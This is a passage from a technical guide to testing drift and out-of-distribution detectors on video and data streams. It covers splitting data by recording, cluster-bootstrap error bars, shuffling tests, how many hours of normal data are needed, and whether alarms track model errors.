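Inserting an OOD run into a normal recording creates a jump at each end, and a detector of transition shifts may respond to the jump instead of the run. The test should therefore include an equal number of joins between two normal recordings. If the detector also raises alarms at those joins, its success on the OOD runs is only weak evidence that it detects OOD inputs.

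For the stream in abnormal order, a useful first check is that single scores look the same before and after the change, with an AUROC near 0.5. The stream should also contain more than one kind of disorder. Besides the noise described earlier, Nasvytis and colleagues used noise in which each value depends on the one two steps before. Its lag-1 correlation is zero, so a monitor that computes only $r_1$ would miss it. DEXTER, which computes many statistics, reached an AUROC of 0.83. With a CUSUM added, DEXTER took 28 steps on average to raise an alarm, while PEDM with a CUSUM took 200, apparently the whole episode.

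Slow drift mainly tests how the detector handles its reference. In the earlier example of haze that thickens over 10,000 frames, a CUSUM would probably miss the shift if it kept updating its reference. With a fixed reference, independent scores and a threshold of 10, it would typically raise an alarm after about 3,000 frames, when the average score has risen by only 0.3 standard deviations.

### Splitting by recording, place or patient

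Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if a tester splits frames at random between the reference and test sets, most normal test frames will have a near-duplicate in the reference set. Their scores will be unrealistically low, which makes false alarms look rarer and OOD inputs look easier to separate than they are. All frames of a recording should therefore go in the same set, whether that is the training data, the coreset, the reference window, the calibration set or the test set.

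The size of the error varies. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured it on 23 scenes from an animated film, using networks that separate an image into surface colour and lighting. Splitting the frames at random instead of by scene raised the measured quality by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, and by more than 10 decibels after longer training. In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026), the accuracy of cervical cell classifiers fell from 90.5% to 78.4% on one collection when cells from the same slide no longer appeared in both training and test data, but only from 97.1% to 96.2% on another.

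A single summary number can hide the effect. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), splitting network traffic at random instead of by capture session raised the share of attacks caught from 80% to 94% but hardly changed the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms.

Splitting by recording is not always enough, because two recordings may come from the same patient or street. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described drives through the same location in opposite directions, which produce different-looking images of the same place. The right unit to split by depends on where the monitor will be used. A monitor meant for new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals whose data wasn't used to build it, while later weeks from the same camera are a fair test for a monitor that will stay on that camera.

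### Error bars over recordings

Suppose a test covers 20 normal recordings of 10,000 frames each, and the detector flags 5% of the frames. Treating the 200,000 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 5.1%. But flags cluster within recordings. If the flags of two frames from the same recording have an average correlation of $\rho$, and each recording has $m$ frames, the variance is larger by a factor of

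$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is about 1,000, so the 200,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. The interval is then roughly 2% to 8%.

A cluster bootstrap gives such an interval without an estimate of $\rho$. The tester draws 20 recordings at random with replacement, computes the false-alarm rate from all of their frames, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, resamples camera sites in this way. With only about five recordings, the bootstrap becomes unreliable, and listing the result for each recording is more honest.

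To compare two detectors, the tester should compute the difference in their performance on each recording and then bootstrap the differences. Some recordings are hard for every detector, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation.

### Comparing a score with and without the temporal step

A new temporal detector often comes with a new per-sample score, so a better result could come from the score or from the use of temporal correlation. To isolate the benefit of temporal correlation, the tester uses the same score in two versions of the detector, one that applies a threshold to single inputs and one that uses the window or CUSUM. The tester sets both thresholds to give the same number of false alarms per hour on normal recordings, then compares the share of OOD runs each version catches and how long each takes to detect them.

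An AUROC cannot replace this comparison, because it does not determine the false-alarm rate. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, and set each threshold to catch 90% of the unusual frames. The median false-alarm rate was 89% of normal frames, or about 31,900 false alarms per hour at 10 frames per second. Even for detectors tested on the collection they were built for, the median was 73%.

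Those figures are based on individual frames, but an operator experiences a burst of flagged frames as one interruption, so it is better to merge alarms that are, say, less than ten seconds apart. The tester has to use the same merging rule for both versions and should also report the share of normal time spent under an alert.

In the bell-curve example, one false alarm per hour at 30 frames per second allows one flagged frame in 108,000, which requires a threshold of 4.3 standard deviations. If OOD inputs raise the average score by one standard deviation, a single-input detector takes about 1,900 frames (64 seconds) to flag one, while a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes about 20 frames (0.7 seconds). These figures assume independent scores, and the gain will be smaller with real video.

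A plain moving average of the score is a useful third version to test. If it does as well as a trained temporal network, the network is not worth the extra work.

### Shuffling the test streams

A detector may respond to individual inputs, to runs, or to the order of inputs. Two kinds of shuffling distinguish these cases. Shuffling within runs reorders the inputs inside each OOD run and each normal stretch but keeps the boundaries in place. Shuffling the whole stream also breaks up the runs.

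| What the detector relies on | After shuffling within runs | After shuffling the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | Detection unchanged | Detection unchanged |
| Runs | Detection about the same or better | Detection mostly lost |
| Order | Detection lost | Detection lost |

The tester has to shuffle the normal stretches as well as the OOD runs. Otherwise, a detector of transition shifts could identify the OOD runs because they are the only shuffled part. Shuffling also changes the false-alarm rate, so each version of the stream needs its own threshold, set on normal recordings shuffled in the same way.

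A window test may even improve after shuffling within runs. Shuffling a long normal run spreads its steady scenes over many windows, so the scores in each window are closer to independent and the threshold can be lower. The improvement measures how much serial correlation had reduced the detector's performance.

The number of alarms can be misleading when the whole stream has been shuffled. If half of the inputs are OOD, every window of 50 is about half OOD, and the spoken-word detector's expected signal is 2.05 standard deviations everywhere. The detector will raise many alarms, but they won't show where the OOD inputs are. The test should therefore measure whether the detector flags OOD inputs more often than normal ones.

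Results are often mixed. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) examined whether frame timing differs between virtual-reality headset models. In one dataset, 41 of 45 pairs of headsets differed significantly, and 29 still did after the frame times in each recording were shuffled. Both the order of the frame times and their distribution therefore contributed to the difference.

Shuffling is random, so it needs repeating. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) shuffled the events in about 63,000 patients' records 50 times. Shuffling worsened most measures of the model's performance, but the model caught more of the patients who went to hospital. A tester who looked only at missed cases would have concluded that the correct order made the model worse.

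Another variant, from *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026), shuffles every frame in a window except the newest. If performance drops only when the newest frame is shuffled too, the model relies mainly on that frame rather than on the order of the earlier ones.

Shuffling can also reveal a fault in the monitor itself. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, the complete system raised false alarms in all 60 runs even on shuffled data, where serial correlation could not be the cause. With online learning of its settings turned off, it raised false alarms in 1 of 60 runs. The complete system was still learning how noisy its forecasts were, and the monitor flagged the gradual change in its scores as drift.

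### How much normal data is needed

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show at 95% confidence that there is less than one false alarm per 100 hours, this chance has to be at most 5% when $\lambda = 1/100$:

$$e^{-T/100} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge 100 \times \ln 20 \approx 300 \text{ hours}.$$

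A test with some alarms can still meet the target, but it has to be longer:

| False alarms seen | Hours of normal data needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 474 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The tester has to choose the length of the test in advance, because extending it after each alarm until the numbers look good gives the detector several chances to pass. The recordings used to set the threshold do not count towards the total, and if the tester changes the threshold after seeing the results, the test has to start again with new recordings. The 739 hours of normal video that Khalili and colleagues collected would be enough for this target with two false alarms, but not three.

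The test must run longer if alarms cluster. If alarms come in bursts of five, one alarm per 100 hours means one burst per 500 hours, and a detector with exactly that rate has a 55% chance of raising no alarms in 300 hours. The test would need 1,500 hours for the same confidence. Counting each burst as one alarm reduces the requirement to 300 hours, but the result then applies to the rate of bursts, not individual alarms.

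Alarms also cluster by place. Suppose one camera in ten causes constant false alarms, perhaps because it faces a flashing sign. A test with 100 hours from each of three cameras would miss the problem 73% of the time. The test needs 29 cameras to have a 95% chance of including at least one with this problem. Ten hours from each of 30 cameras is much better evidence than 100 hours from each of three, provided that the ten hours cover day, night and different weather.

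### Whether alarms track the model's errors

A detector can pass all these tests and still indicate little about whether the model's predictions are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its level on the original data. Measuring that increase requires correct answers for at least part of the test stream.

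In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) compared detector scores with accuracy on a stream of ImageNet photographs as a corruption, such as noise or pixelation, increased from level 0 to level 5. Over a sliding window of 64 images, they computed the average score, where higher meant more confident, and the share of correct predictions. In their illustrated example, the two had a correlation of 0.98. Across 19 corruptions, the average correlation was 0.96 for the best scores, which included the maximum softmax probability and a combination of 14 scores, and 0.81 for the Mahalanobis score.

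Steadily worsening corruption is an easy case, because any two quantities that both change steadily will be highly correlated. If accuracy falls in equal steps from 76% to 16% over six equally long levels, the random error in a 64-image accuracy, about 6 percentage points, is small compared with the total fall. A signal that gave only the corruption level would then have a correlation of 0.96 with the measured accuracy. A running count of the images would reach 0.95 in absolute value, which is higher than the Mahalanobis score's correlation.

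A harder test would raise and lower the corruption several times and include changes that do not affect accuracy. It could also compute the correlation separately within each level, where a clock would have no advantage. Dadalto and colleagues used separate photographs, so their stream also lacks the serial correlation of video.

In a natural stream, a detector can raise an alarm even though the model's accuracy has not dropped. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group in the order they were taken, before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their monitor, which compared both the images and the classifier's outputs with earlier ones, detected the first wave after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC over 14 conditions stayed stable. They still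 consider such an alarm a useful reason to re-evaluate the model. They also found, in artificially shifted samples, that averages can hide changes in performance on single conditions, so a stable average does not prove that the shift was harmless.

The monitor also needed a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients, the monitor never detected the change with 500 images, but it detected a 40% increase with 4,000. A small clinic could take months to collect that many images.

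Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, explain how an alarm can correctly signal a change without meaning that the classifier is making errors. They moved the embeddings of chest X-rays in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A test on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six of these cases, and a test on the logits in none. When they tested two classifiers on 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blur and rotation, the embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%.

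The logits were a better guide to only some kinds of harm. The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted the rise in the Brier score, the mean squared error of those probabilities. But it predicted the loss of AUROC less accurately than guessing the average loss would, and a signal from the embeddings predicted that loss best. A tester therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a signal.

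Errors can also rise without any alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a detector without labels cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers unless the inputs also change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot whose fingers had worn smooth, a change that did not show in its camera images. The robot failed at its task, but the score of a fixed monitor peaked at 0.71, just below its threshold of 0.73. A version of the monitor that kept learning from past episodes raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds. This example was selected and is not a typical case.

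Natural streams in which a model clearly gets worse are hard to find. *When to Retrain* (2026) screened public datasets for a shift that measurably harms a model, accepting two and rejecting three. On one rejected dataset, from pump sensors, the model was at least 99.97% accurate both before and after an artificial shift. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses ten years of news headlines, counts a year-to-year change only if a fixed model loses at least 2 percentage points of accuracy. This rule is sensible for measuring missed failures, but the test should also include harmless changes, because they reveal unnecessary alarms.

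If an alarm triggers an automatic response, the test has to include that response. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, simulated models that restart learning after every alarm. Restarting helped when the change in the data was severe. In one set of streams with a mild change, models whose detector correctly found the change made more errors than models that kept learning without restarting. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of model, detector and data.

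Once the monitor is in use, an operator can check its alarms by labelling random inputs from alarm periods and quiet periods and comparing the error rates. Distinguishing a 20% error rate from a 10% one with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 200 independent inputs from each kind of period. The alarm inputs should come from many separate alarms, since 200 frames from one foggy morning provide little information about the next alarm.
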